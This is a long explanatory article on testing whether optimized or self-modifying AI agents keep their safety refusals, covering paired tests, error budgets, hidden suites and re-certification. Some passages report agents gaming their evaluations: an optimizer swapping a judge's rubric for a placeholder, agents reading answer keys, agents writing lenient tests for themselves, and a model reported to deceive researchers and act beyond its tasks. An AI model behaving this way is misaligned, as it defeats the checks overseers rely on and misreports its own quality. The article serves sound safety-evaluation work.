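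The runs are often less independent than they look, because test writers tend to produce many variants of one request, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The shop's 3,000 runs then count as about 880 independent runs, and the bound rises from 0.1 to roughly 0.34 percent. Similarly, if a red-teamer sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the last reply, they count as one trial.

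The bound also applies only to the kind of request that the shop sampled. Passing a list of past failures shows that those failures have not returned, but it gives no failure rate for real customers because the list isn't a random sample. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This doesn't make the benchmarks a poor sample of attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use. Only the fresh cases, drawn at random, can give the shop a failure rate for its own customers.

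### Comparing two versions request by request

Even a good agent sometimes fails on difficult requests, so the gate has to compare two imperfect versions. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 harmful requests, many of them disguised. The original agent refuses 950 and a quantized version refuses 945, a net drop of half a percentage point. Comparing the results request by request shows that the quantized version has 30 new failures, partly offset in the total by 25 requests that it refuses and the original did not.

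Four possible rules reach different decisions:

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The average may fall by at most one point | It fell by 0.5 points | accept |
| Reject if a paired test detects a decline | Chance would explain the result | accept |
| Accept only if a paired test shows that the decline is under one point | The decline could be 1.7 points | reject |
| No refusal may be lost | 30 were lost | reject |

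The paired test in the second row is McNemar's test. It excludes the 945 requests on which the versions agree and checks whether chance could explain the 30 to 25 split among the other 55. Tossing a fair coin 55 times gives 30 or more heads about 30 percent of the time, so the test detects no decline.

Failing to detect a decline is a poor reason to accept the new version, because a shop could make a decline harder to detect by testing fewer requests. The third rule accepts the new version only if the 95 percent upper bound on the decline is below the one-point margin. The standard error of the paired difference is √55/1,000, or 0.74 points, so the upper bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.74, or about 1.7 points, and the new version fails. If quantization had no real effect and 5.5 percent of requests still flipped by chance, the shop would need about 3,400 requests to have an 80 percent chance of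 passing.

Pairing already reduces the number of requests needed for a given precision. If the shop had tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 requests, the standard error would have been 1.0 points instead of 0.74, because differences in difficulty between the samples would have added noise.

Neither paired test depends on which refusals were lost, so a cluster of losses on the most dangerous mixture can go unnoticed. The no-flip rule catches such a cluster, but on a list of 1,000 requests it would reject almost any new version, and often the old one too.

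### Flips without any change

Suppose the original agent always refuses 890 of the requests and refuses each of the other 110 half the time. If the shop ran this agent twice, it would refuse about 945 requests each time, but in the second run it would comply with about 27 requests it had refused in the first, and refuse about 27 others it had complied with. Random sampling alone could therefore explain the 30 lost refusals.

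Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this effect on safety behavior. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, 13 to 24 percent of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, 5 to 12 percent still did. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic probably caused some of these differences in labels, and inconsistent judging probably caused others. One model gave identical answers all five times to 154 requests, but the judge labeled the answers to nine of those requests inconsistently.

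To separate real losses from chance, the shop can rerun the 55 flipped requests ten times with each version. If both versions refuse a request about five times in ten, the original flip was chance, but a drop from ten refusals to two is a real loss. The shop should count only the new runs, because the 55 requests were selected partly by chance results in the original runs.

The test suite should also record how often each version refuses a request, not just whether it refuses in most runs. In Larsen's tests of one Llama model at a temperature of 1.0, a single run matched the majority of five runs for 90.3 percent of requests, and three runs matched it for 94.8 percent. But if the agent refuses a request six times in ten, the majority result is a refusal, even though a customer may get the agent to comply by asking again. For requests that a model complied with at least once, an attacker would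 typically need about two attempts to get it to comply.

One run of each version can also miss a real change. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured accuracy rather than safety, asking successive versions of two small models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. For the Llama pair, a comparison of single runs at temperature zero flagged 329 questions as changed, and a quarter of those changes were within the noise of the repeated runs. It also missed 179 (42 percent) of the 425 questions that Cacioli classed as reliably changed. That percentage is probably too high, because Cacioli used one error estimate for all questions. A drop from six correct answers in ten to four therefore counted as reliable, but on a question the model gets right half the time, chance produces a gap that large about half the time.

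### Gates in practice

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that improve by editing a skill document, a file of instructions about workflow and tools. An optimizer called SkillOpt proposes the edits. Its standard gate keeps any edit that raises the average score on a validation set, and SAGE adds two safeguards.

One safeguard in SAGE compares results task by task. If an edit fixes w tasks and breaks ℓ, SAGE requires w − λℓ to be positive, where λ is at least 1. With λ = 2, an edit that breaks ten tasks has to fix more than twenty. SAGE also caps the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. The other safeguard tests whether the gains could be luck. For λ = 1, this is a one-sided version of McNemar's test. An edit that fixes five tasks and breaks three is rejected because, if fixes and breaks were equally likely, a result at least that good would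 occur 36 percent of the time. An edit that fixes eight and breaks none passes because the corresponding figure is 0.4 percent.

Wang and colleagues ran SAGE with four models on five benchmarks, which covered mathematics, spreadsheets, search questions, office documents and simulated household tasks. The regression rate, which is the share of already solved tasks that an accepted edit breaks, fell in 19 of the 20 combinations and stayed the same in the other. With DeepSeek-V4, it fell from 36.5 percent to zero in mathematics and from 42.8 percent to zero on office documents, but only from 4.8 to 3.7 percent on search questions. A gate that rejected every edit would also have a regression rate of zero, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many edits SAGE accepted. Final scores were higher than with the standard gate in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. This suggests that SAGE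 let useful edits through, but confirming it would require the score of the unedited document.

All five benchmarks measure task success, so the results don't cover refusals. The shop could run the same comparison on harmful requests, but it would need a different acceptance rule. SAGE accepts an edit only if there is evidence of improvement, which makes sense when the edit is supposed to raise the score. Quantization isn't supposed to make a model refuse more, so SAGE's rule would reject nearly every quantized model, including those that refuse as reliably as the original. A non-inferiority test would suit quantization better. SAGE's guarantee also covers only a single comparison, not a long search that reuses the same validation tasks.

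*Enmo Safety* (2026) describes a gate that did measure safety. One model proposed changes to the safety layer around Claude Haiku 4.5, and the gate scored each version on unsafe behavior and on refusals of harmless requests. It accepted two of eight candidates over seven rounds, both of them prompt clauses against over-refusal. The first reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3 to 26.7 percent while unsafe behavior stayed at 1.1 percent, and the second lowered unsafe behavior to zero. The gate rejected two clauses that would have raised unsafe behavior to 2.2 and 3.3 percent. These rates differ in steps of 1.1 points, so there were probably only about 90 scored responses, and one or two answers probably decided each case. The developers later changed the gate to compare only items scored under both versions. Without that rule, a version could look safer just because the judge had failed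 to score some of its worst answers.

### Predicting which cases will break

Running thousands of requests several times is expensive, so it would help to know in advance which ones an update is likely to break. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could predict this in six updates of open models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals, such as the model's confidence in its answer, came from a single version. Others measured how much the old and new versions differed on the same input, for instance in the probabilities they gave to each token.

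No signal predicted negative flips well in every setting. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while measures of divergence helped more often on harder mathematics and code. The best signal also varied between updates, and combining several rarely beat the best one. Cases that were hard for the old model were not the only ones to break. On one programming benchmark, the old model's confidence predicted negative flips little better than guessing for most updates.

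The signals also weakened under realistic conditions. Sheng and Lu rate a signal by the chance that it ranks a random broken case above a random unbroken one, where 50 percent is guessing. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence scored 82 to 85 percent when they counted only questions the old model had answered correctly. A deployed system can't identify those questions in advance, and across all questions the score was 59 to 63 percent. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. The old model got some of these requests wrong when the new one would have handled them correctly, so only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

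These experiments measured only task performance. It may be easier to predict which refusals will break, since quantization seems to break those that were already weak in the original model, but nobody has shown that this holds for the other optimization steps. Until someone does, the shop has to run the whole suite on every candidate it might deploy.

### Failures that the suite doesn't contain

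The main objection to regression suites is that they catch only the failures their developers thought to test for. AFlow's coding workflow lost most of its refusals of malware requests, and a suite of ordinary programming problems would not have detected the loss. Chishti and colleagues concede that their own tests have no principled guarantee of coverage.

One response is to generate new test cases for each change. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied code that language models had repaired after a software library changed. The gate released 41 percent of the wrong repairs when it used typical inputs, but 6.5 percent when at least one input exercised the documented change. A cheap model that had not seen the repaired program wrote three inputs that lowered the rate to 7 percent, so the inputs didn't have to come from an expert.

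The shop could use this method for prompts and scaffolds, with a comparison of the old and new text in place of the library's release note. If the comparison shows that the identity check is gone from the prompt, a model can write test conversations in which a stranger asks about someone else's order. Quantization and distillation don't produce a similar description of what changed, so test cases generated for those steps are guesses.

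A different approach is to estimate the chance that the next run will show a new kind of failure. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 runs, a classic estimate puts that chance at about 12 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as the bound is low enough. The method can score whole agent runs, including their tool calls.

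On records of real coding sessions, Li and colleagues needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10 percent. Ten percent is far too high for a failure as serious as a toxic gas recipe, and lowering the bound further takes more sessions. The method also treats every kind of failure alike, so a rare disaster can remain possible even when the bound is low. The test sessions must come from the same mix of tasks as real use, or differ from it in a known way. Because an optimization step can create new kinds of failure, runs of the old version don't count toward the new version's bound.

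The shop can also use real traffic to find failures the suite missed. Zhou recommends a shadow deployment, in which the new version processes real requests but nobody acts on its output, followed by a limited rollout with stopping rules set in advance. In a shadow deployment, customers reply to the old agent, so the test can't show how a conversation with the new one would have continued. A limited rollout does show this, but it will include few harmful requests. If the shop has 100,000 conversations a month, sends 5 percent of them to the new agent, and gets a harmful request in one of every 1,000, the new agent will receive about five harmful requests a month. Even if it complied with a fifth of them, it would fail only about once a month.

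The absence of reported problems after release is therefore weak evidence that a gate works. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a team that used a gate for more than 20 internal releases over four weeks and never rolled back a version the gate had approved. Even if the gate had approved 20 versions, seeing no rollbacks would be compatible with a rollback rate of up to 14 percent. A rollback also requires someone to notice the problem. Monitoring can catch failures that the tests didn't cover, but only after they have reached a customer. A monitor that uses the same judge model as the test suite will also miss the same kinds of harm.

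## Testing many candidates against the same safety suite

A regression suite is most reliable when a team uses it to test one finished version. An optimizer may test hundreds of candidates on the same requests. Each candidate is another chance for an unsafe version to pass by luck, and each score the optimizer receives helps it fit later candidates to those requests.

### Luck, selection and feedback

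Suppose the shop accepts a version only if it refuses all 150 harmful requests in its suite. A version that complies with 2 percent of such requests still passes with probability 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. That risk may be tolerable for one candidate, but if a search produces 100 such candidates, about five will pass. If the search also produces ten safe candidates that all pass, about a third of the accepted versions will be unsafe.

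Choosing the candidate with the highest score adds another error, because that score tends to overstate the candidate's true refusal rate. If ten versions each refuse 95 percent of harmful requests and a team tests each on 200 such requests, the highest score will average about 97 percent. Wang and colleagues, who built the SAGE gate, call this the Optimizer's Curse.

Feedback to the optimizer makes the suite's scores more misleading than luck does. If the optimizer sees which requests failed, it can add a sentence to the prompt about each one, until the prompt passes the whole suite but handles other harmful requests no better than before. Showing only the total score slows this down but doesn't stop it, because the optimizer can still add a rule about, for example, one brand of drain cleaner and keep it if the score rises.

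Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that the usual corrections for multiple tests account for luck and selection but not for feedback. These corrections assume that nobody used the test data to choose the candidates, which is false once a candidate depends on earlier scores from the same suite.

A search that tests every candidate on the same problems can accept many changes that don't help. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used a separate language model to suggest edits to the prompts of small Qwen models for grade-school mathematics, and kept every edit that raised the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. The Qwen models' answers varied from run to run, and no large improvement was available, but each search still accepted 13 to 21 edits. On 120 fresh problems, 72 to 100 percent of the accepted edits brought no improvement, and the smallest model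 ended up 4.9 points less accurate than it began.

### A hidden suite

One remedy is to use two sets of tests. The optimizer searches on a development set and has full access to the results. A hidden suite then determines whether the candidate is accepted, and the optimizer receives only "accept" or "reject".

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, tested how much it matters to keep an audit's scores secret from the agents. Their agents wrote programs to play Atari games and revised them over ten rounds. A hidden audit compared each new program with the current one and blocked clear regressions. For Breakout, they also ran a version that revealed the audit's scores, which lowered the final result for five of six models and made no difference for the sixth. The largest drop was from 35.1 to 12.7 points. The direction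 of the effect is more reliable than its size, because each of these figures is an average of three runs, and the runs behind the 35.1 differed by up to 52 points.

The audit could also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its score under deployment conditions had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. The audit compared each program with the last accepted one and tolerated small losses, so performance could drift down slowly in a way that comparison with a fixed reference prevents.

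### Dividing an error budget

The shop can also make the test stricter for each candidate. If it wants at most a 5 percent chance of accepting any unsafe version among 100, it can allow each candidate a false-pass rate of 0.05 percent. Each extra request multiplies an unsafe version's chance of passing by 0.98, so this takes 377 requests without a failure instead of about 150. The longer suite also rejects more good candidates. A version that fails on only one request in 1,000 would pass the shorter suite 86 percent of the time and the longer one 69 percent.

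If the suite is hidden and the search stops at the first accepted candidate, this simple division is enough. Until a candidate is accepted, the optimizer receives only rejections. Its fortieth candidate is the one it would have proposed after any 39 rejections, so that candidate can't depend on the suite's contents.

If the search continues after an acceptance, the timing of that acceptance carries information. Two acceptances in the first 99 rounds can occur in 4,851 different combinations of rounds, and each may lead the optimizer to a different hundredth candidate. REUSE, the method of Sun and colleagues, makes the test strict enough to cover every such history. In round t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per round, each candidate gets an error allowance of

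δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where α is the total error budget and C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with acceptances. For the hundredth round in the example, with one candidate per round and α = 5 percent, δ is about one in 12 billion. Under the shop's zero-failure rule, that would take about 1,150 requests. The figure is surprisingly affordable, because the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of the strictness.

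REUSE itself tests for improvement on paired results. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement on the kind of task sampled. This guarantee requires that the hidden set be a random sample not used in development, and that the optimizer receive only the decisions. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) uses a similar count of possible histories to limit the loss from each accepted change.

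To test REUSE, Sun and colleagues had a language model improve a program that classifies forest cover. It proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and they repeated the search 30 times. These are the results with a hidden set of 2,000 examples:

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
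| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Budget divided equally | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE beat the equal division partly because it uses more of its budget early, when large improvements are easiest to find. Its allowance per candidate in the first round is 50 times as large, although part of that goes to estimating the size of the gain. The experiment shows that correcting for histories need not slow progress much, but it doesn't show that the correction was necessary, because the equal division made no false acceptances either. The experiment measured only accuracy, and Sun and colleagues leave safety measures to future work.

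Another safeguard is to limit what the optimizer can build. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) combines a required margin of improvement with a cap on the complexity of the models an agent can reach, and assumes independent validation data. A cap on prompt length would serve a similar purpose for the shop, since a short prompt has no room for a rule for each request in the suite.

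### A test that allows early stopping

Running the full suite on every candidate is wasteful because the result is often clear early. But stopping as soon as the results look good makes an ordinary significance test more likely to accept a candidate that is no improvement. Suppose a new prompt is no better than the old one, so when only one of them handles a request correctly, it is equally likely to be either. An engineer checks the results after 5, 8 and 11 such disagreements, and accepts the new prompt if, at any check, chance would produce a lead at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Each check alone would wrongly accept at most 3.5 percent of such prompts. The three checks together would accept 6.3 percent, and further checks would add to that.

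A betting test avoids the problem. The engineer starts with $1 of play money and, at each disagreement, bets half of it on the new prompt. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The engineer accepts the prompt if the money reaches $20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5^8 is 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

For a worthless prompt, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. No stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable. If the engineer tests 100 worthless prompts with $1 each, the prompts will end with an average total of $100, whenever each test stops. No prompt's balance can fall below zero, so on average at most five can finish with $20 or more. The false-acceptance rate is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the engineer checks the results after every request.

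With different odds, the same kind of bet can test whether a version complies with fewer than 2 percent of harmful requests. Each refusal multiplies the money by 1.0102, and each violation halves it. The bet is fair at a violation rate of exactly 2 percent and loses money on average at any higher rate. The money reaches $20 after 296 refusals in a row, and each violation adds about 68 to the number of refusals needed. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes how developers can use such tests to choose among hundreds of settings while running most of their evaluations on the promising ones.

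PACE is the first version of the bet, with the same stakes and $20 threshold. ZayxShawn tried it on agents whose prompt contained one deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large, known improvement. In five runs with each of two models, PACE accepted only that change. The rule that kept every higher-scoring change accepted about three changes per run, of which 30 to 42 percent were false. PACE also needed about 18 percent fewer evaluations.

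The planted improvement was large enough for the test to detect. If each of the 40 problems counts once, a candidate must win at least eight more than it loses to be accepted, a lead of 20 percentage points. With a milder handicap worth 18 points, PACE recovered 14 on average. Its guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so testing 100 candidates with no real improvement could still produce five false acceptances. The proof also doesn't cover candidates fitted to the reused problems.

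### Budgets for long searches

An agent that keeps modifying itself has no last round, so nobody can divide the error budget by the number of tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, gives the k-th test a share that shrinks fast enough for the total never to exceed the budget:

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × (ln(k+1))²)

If the total error budget is 5 percent, the first test gets 3.1 percent, the tenth 0.026 percent and the hundredth 0.0007 percent. The gate compares the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes a lower bound on the gain that remains valid each time the results are checked. It then subtracts an allowance from that bound because an edit can change the data later used to judge the system. A ledger records every decision and the share of the budget it used, so an auditor can check the total.

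Sengupta took the statistical parts from published results, but calls it an open conjecture whether their guarantees survive when the agent generates its own edits and data. The experiments don't settle this question. With two strong models, the complete system solved four or five more of 52 real software problems than a control version did, but Sengupta left the edit gate out of those runs because it took too long.

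Limiting the chance of accepting even one bad change can stop progress altogether. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several gates over 30 rounds of changes to an agent's scaffold, using reading and programming tasks. Two gates that controlled the error for the whole run accepted only three changes between them in 60 runs. The paper's own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are worse than the version they replace by a stated margin or more. It divides the error budget with the help of a language model's predictions about which candidates are promising. Bad predictions may cause the search to miss improvements, but the limit still holds.

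TRUST needs an assumption about how much reusing an example inflates a bad candidate's average advantage on it. Gao and colleagues assumed at most two percentage points in their experiments, and they offer no way to find the right figure from data. In one setting, the share of accepted changes that brought no improvement was 23 percent without a correction and zero with a correction three times the usual size.

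Across six combinations of model and task, that share averaged 2.8 percent with TRUST, compared with 45.6 percent for a rule that accepted any candidate with a higher score. Scores rose by an average of 24.8 points with TRUST and 22.4 with PACE, although PACE made slightly fewer bad acceptances.

The formal guarantee was much weaker than these results. With the settings used, it allows 30 percent of accepted changes, on average, to lose ten points or more. The shop couldn't accept that rate for refusals of toxic gas requests. A limit on the share of bad changes suits a long series of small, reversible edits better than choosing one version for customers, where no other changes can offset a mistake. The test also compares each version only with its predecessor, so the losses it tolerates could add up.

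### What a guarantee about the score leaves out

All these methods limit wrong acceptances only as judged by the measured score. If the shop's judge model overlooks every harmful answer written as fiction, a version that gives such answers passes however carefully the shop divides its error budget. Adding tests makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the judge's error.

A search also tends to find such gaps. Wahi, whose contract-review system lost its tax rules to a mislabeled example, describes an optimizer meant to make a judge's ratings of code agree with human ratings. The optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any ratings, and the test program silently recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder.

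Other agents passed tests in ways that wouldn't be possible in real use. In one contract-analysis suite, agents reached a perfect score by reading answer keys left in their environment. Wahi reports that the score without cheating was 68.1 percent of the 47 cases. Wahi also lists agents that imitated the judge's phrasing, and proposes adding "canary" cases that agents can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score becomes evidence of it. The shop could add a question about an order that doesn't exist and treat a "correct" answer as a sign of cheating.

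In theory, a candidate can defeat any automatic gate that must always reach a decision. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, and that a gate with random decisions can't reliably do so either. A gate can still avoid approving any bad version if it is allowed to reject some good ones, as a gate that rejects everything does.

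The guarantee holds again if the gate tests a limited number of candidates for a limited time, but it covers only behavior within that time. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the score measured within the time limit rises with every update while the true score falls. For example, a test that ends at step 99 would miss an agent that issues unapproved refunds only after its hundredth step.

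*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, advises developers to report final results with a different judge from the one that guided the search, such as a stronger model or one with different criteria. A candidate that scored well by exploiting the first judge's errors may score worse with the second, unless both judges miss the same harm.

### Who may change the gate

An optimizer that can edit the tests, the threshold or the judge can make any version pass, so the safety invariant is no longer fixed. This can easily happen without any intent to cheat, as it did with the Atari agents. Guo and colleagues let the agents write both their programs and the tests for them. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 70 percent on the agent's tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than choosing moves at random.

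On Breakout, four of six models did worse when they could make only edits that made the tests stricter than when they had no such rule, because an agent can make its tests harder while still testing the wrong situations. Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. If that evidence looks almost the same for good and bad candidates, with probabilities that never differ by more than 0.1, the gate must wrongly accept or wrongly reject at least 45 percent of the time.

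Published systems therefore separate the power to propose a change from the power to accept it:

| System | What the optimizer may write | What it can't touch | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahi's prompt optimizer | A draft edit to the prompt | Files, test runs and the live prompt | Failed training cases and reasons for rejection |
| Guo and colleagues' audit | A program and its own tests | The hidden audit | Accept or reject |
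| Self-healing harness | Rules for its own behavior | The evaluator, gate, replayed cases and approval records | Reports of its failures |

In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses failures, a second drafts the edit and a third reviews it. None of the three can run tests or apply changes. A coordinating agent can do both, but only after the reviewer has approved the edit and it has passed the fixed checks described earlier. A remaining weakness is that the drafting model retains the reviewer's objections between attempts, so it may learn to write edits that pass review without fixing the prompt.

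The last row describes the system in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). After a failure, the agent writes a new rule for itself, and a separate program replays the failed session along with sessions that went well. This replay rejected 383 rules. Of these, 211 had fixed the original failure but damaged something that used to work, so a gate that replayed only the failed session would have accepted them.

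The replay includes at most two sessions that went well, so it can easily miss a refusal that the agent no longer makes. A new rule may also influence the agent's behavior while the rule is still being tested, which the shop shouldn't allow for anything that involves refunds. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't try to bypass the system, for example by storing instructions somewhere else.

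A suite protected from the optimizer still needs updates. Soni's release gate also rejects any change tested only on a stale suite, since a search can fit old tests too closely. The shop could keep its suite, judge and thresholds in a service that the optimizer can call but not edit, much like the refund service, and let only employees update them. Updates should take effect between searches, after the shop has rerun the reference system on the new tests. Otherwise, an employee could drop the three requests that the best candidate failed, an edit the optimizer is blocked from making.

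## Re-certifying the system after it has changed

Every part of a system can pass its gate without anyone having tested the whole. Suppose the shop tests its new prompt with the original model, then the distilled model with the original prompt, and then each of the other two changes on its own. It has tested four combinations but is about to deploy a fifth, which contains all four changes. Re-certification means evaluating that fifth combination afresh after optimization has ended, then deciding whether to deploy it.

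### The system, the evaluator and the power to stop

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating deployed AI, defines what is evaluated as a "configured system", meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and controls. The shop's certificate would list the exact weights file, its 4-bit format, the prompt text, the versions of the scaffold and the refund service, and the sampling settings. If the running system differs in any of these, the certificate does not cover it.

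Repeating a training recipe doesn't produce the same model. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained models to detect false answers, running each of 36 recipes 59 times with different random seeds. With one recipe, most runs scored about 97 percent, but about one in five missed the required level and several did little better than chance. A detector from a failed run may flag nothing, which looks the same as finding no false answers. If the shop retrains its small model or its safety filter every month, it needs to test each new version.

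The evaluator should also come from outside the team that ran the search. Srivastava distinguishes four levels of independence: the team that built the system, a separate team in the same reporting line, a function with its own reporting line, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. When a failure could do serious harm, Srivastava's rules require evidence from more than the builders and bar anyone responsible for the evaluation or the business from approving the release.

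That person also needs the power to stop the release. When a gate rejects a candidate, the optimizer proposes another, but a re-certification can end with no release at all. For Srivastava, the possible outcomes include restricting the system, sending it back for repair and withdrawing it, and an approval expires on a fixed date. If the team feeds the detailed results back to the optimizer and tries again, the evaluation becomes another test in the optimization loop.

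OpenAI stopped a release at this late stage in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so a gate that tested only capability would probably have accepted it. The case shows that a developer's own evaluation can stop a major launch. A cheaper or compressed version of a model already on sale attracts less attention and may never reach such an evaluation.

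### Why separate tests don't add up

Two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and a disguised request for toxic gas scores 0.5. If a new prompt or rounding the weights lowers the score by 0.3, the model still refuses. With both changes, the score falls to −0.1 and the model complies.

The same thing can happen to the violation rate. Say the original agent fails on 1 percent of harmful requests, the version with the new prompt on 1.5 percent, and the quantized version on 1.6 percent. Adding the two increases to the original rate predicts 2.1 percent for the combination, but if the agent came close to complying in many of the cases it refused, the true rate could be 4 percent. The shop can find the true rate only by testing the combination.

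Quantizing a model after safety training can undo part of what the training gained. In tests by Wee and colleagues, instruction and safety training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety exam, from 50.3 to 62.6 percent. Rounding weights and activations to 4 bits with OSTQuant, the best of the existing quantizers they tried, lowered the score to 57.5 percent, erasing 41 percent of the gain. The corresponding loss was 39 percent for Qwen2-7B and 15 percent for Llama-2-7B. GPTQ lowered the Llama-3.1 model's score to 36.6 percent, below its level before safety training, but also raised its perplexity from about 7 to 61, so the model had lost much of its general language ability too. Wee and colleagues also cite evidence that some faults stay dormant at full precision and appear only after quantization.

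Errors from merging and quantization can also accumulate. Merging combines the weights of several specialized models into one. In *E-PMQ*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) merged eight image classifiers that averaged 90.3 percent accuracy on their own tasks. With one common merging method, the merged model averaged 68.0 percent, and rounding its weights to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered that to 65.0. The loss from rounding was much larger on traffic signs, where accuracy fell by 11.5 points.

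GPTQ is designed to reproduce the merged model, including the merge's errors. When Wang and colleagues instead quantized the model to match the outputs of the original specialists, the 4-bit version reached 73.6 percent accuracy, higher than the merged model before quantization. These figures are for accuracy, but the choice of reference matters in the same way for safety, because a quantized model that closely matches a merged one may still have lost refusals that the specialists had.

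A quantization result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of intermediate versions of open models. For SmolLM3, the damage from rounding stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens of training, then rose sharply when the developers reduced the size of the training updates near the end. Later training on long texts reduced the damage, and training for reasoning increased it. Merging helped here, since an average of two versions of SmolLM3 lost less from rounding than either did alone. The two versions came from the same line of training, unlike the eight specialists, which may explain the different result. Neither paper measured refusals, so these results give a reason to test the final version but don't show how much safety it will have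 lost.

Moving a prompt to another model carries a similar risk, because the compiler kept the wording for its effect on the original model. Few studies have directly measured lost refusals after such a move, but two results described earlier suggest the risk is real. The Gemma student that Budathoki and colleagues distilled on plain text complied with more than twice as many harmful requests outside the chat template as inside it. In the EvoSafeHarness searches, the safety layer that suited Claude Sonnet 4.6 was lighter than the one GLM-5 needed. If the shop compiles its prompt on the large model and then switches to the small one, it should test the prompt again and probably recompile it.

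### Updating the safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure as claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence is sufficient to support the claims. In older fields such as aviation, the case stays largely stable until the design changes. But an AI application may depend on another company's model, which that company can change without notice. The application's operator therefore has to fix the model version in its contract or treat every vendor update as a possible change to its own system.

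After a change, the shop checks which evidence for each claim depended on the part that changed. The table shows this check for two cases.

| Claim | Evidence | After quantizing the model | After adding a tool to the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent won't explain how to make toxic gas | Results on harmful requests | Test again | Test again |
| The agent answers harmless questions | Results on matched harmless requests | Test again | Test again |
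| The judge model labels answers correctly | Staff's check of a sample of labels | Check a new sample, since the answers may look different | Check a new sample |
| Large refunds need approval | Tests of the separate refund service | Keep | Keep, if the new tool can't reach the payment system |
| Employees approve only valid refunds | A trial with planted invalid requests | Keep | Keep, if employees see the same information |

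The shop can usually keep its tests. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after an update, only the parts of an evaluation whose object, conditions or assumptions have changed need to be re-examined. Task definitions and scoring procedures often remain usable, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model changes materially. After quantization, the shop can therefore reuse its 1,000 harmful requests and grading criteria, but it needs to run the test again because the old score of 99 percent was measured on the earlier model.

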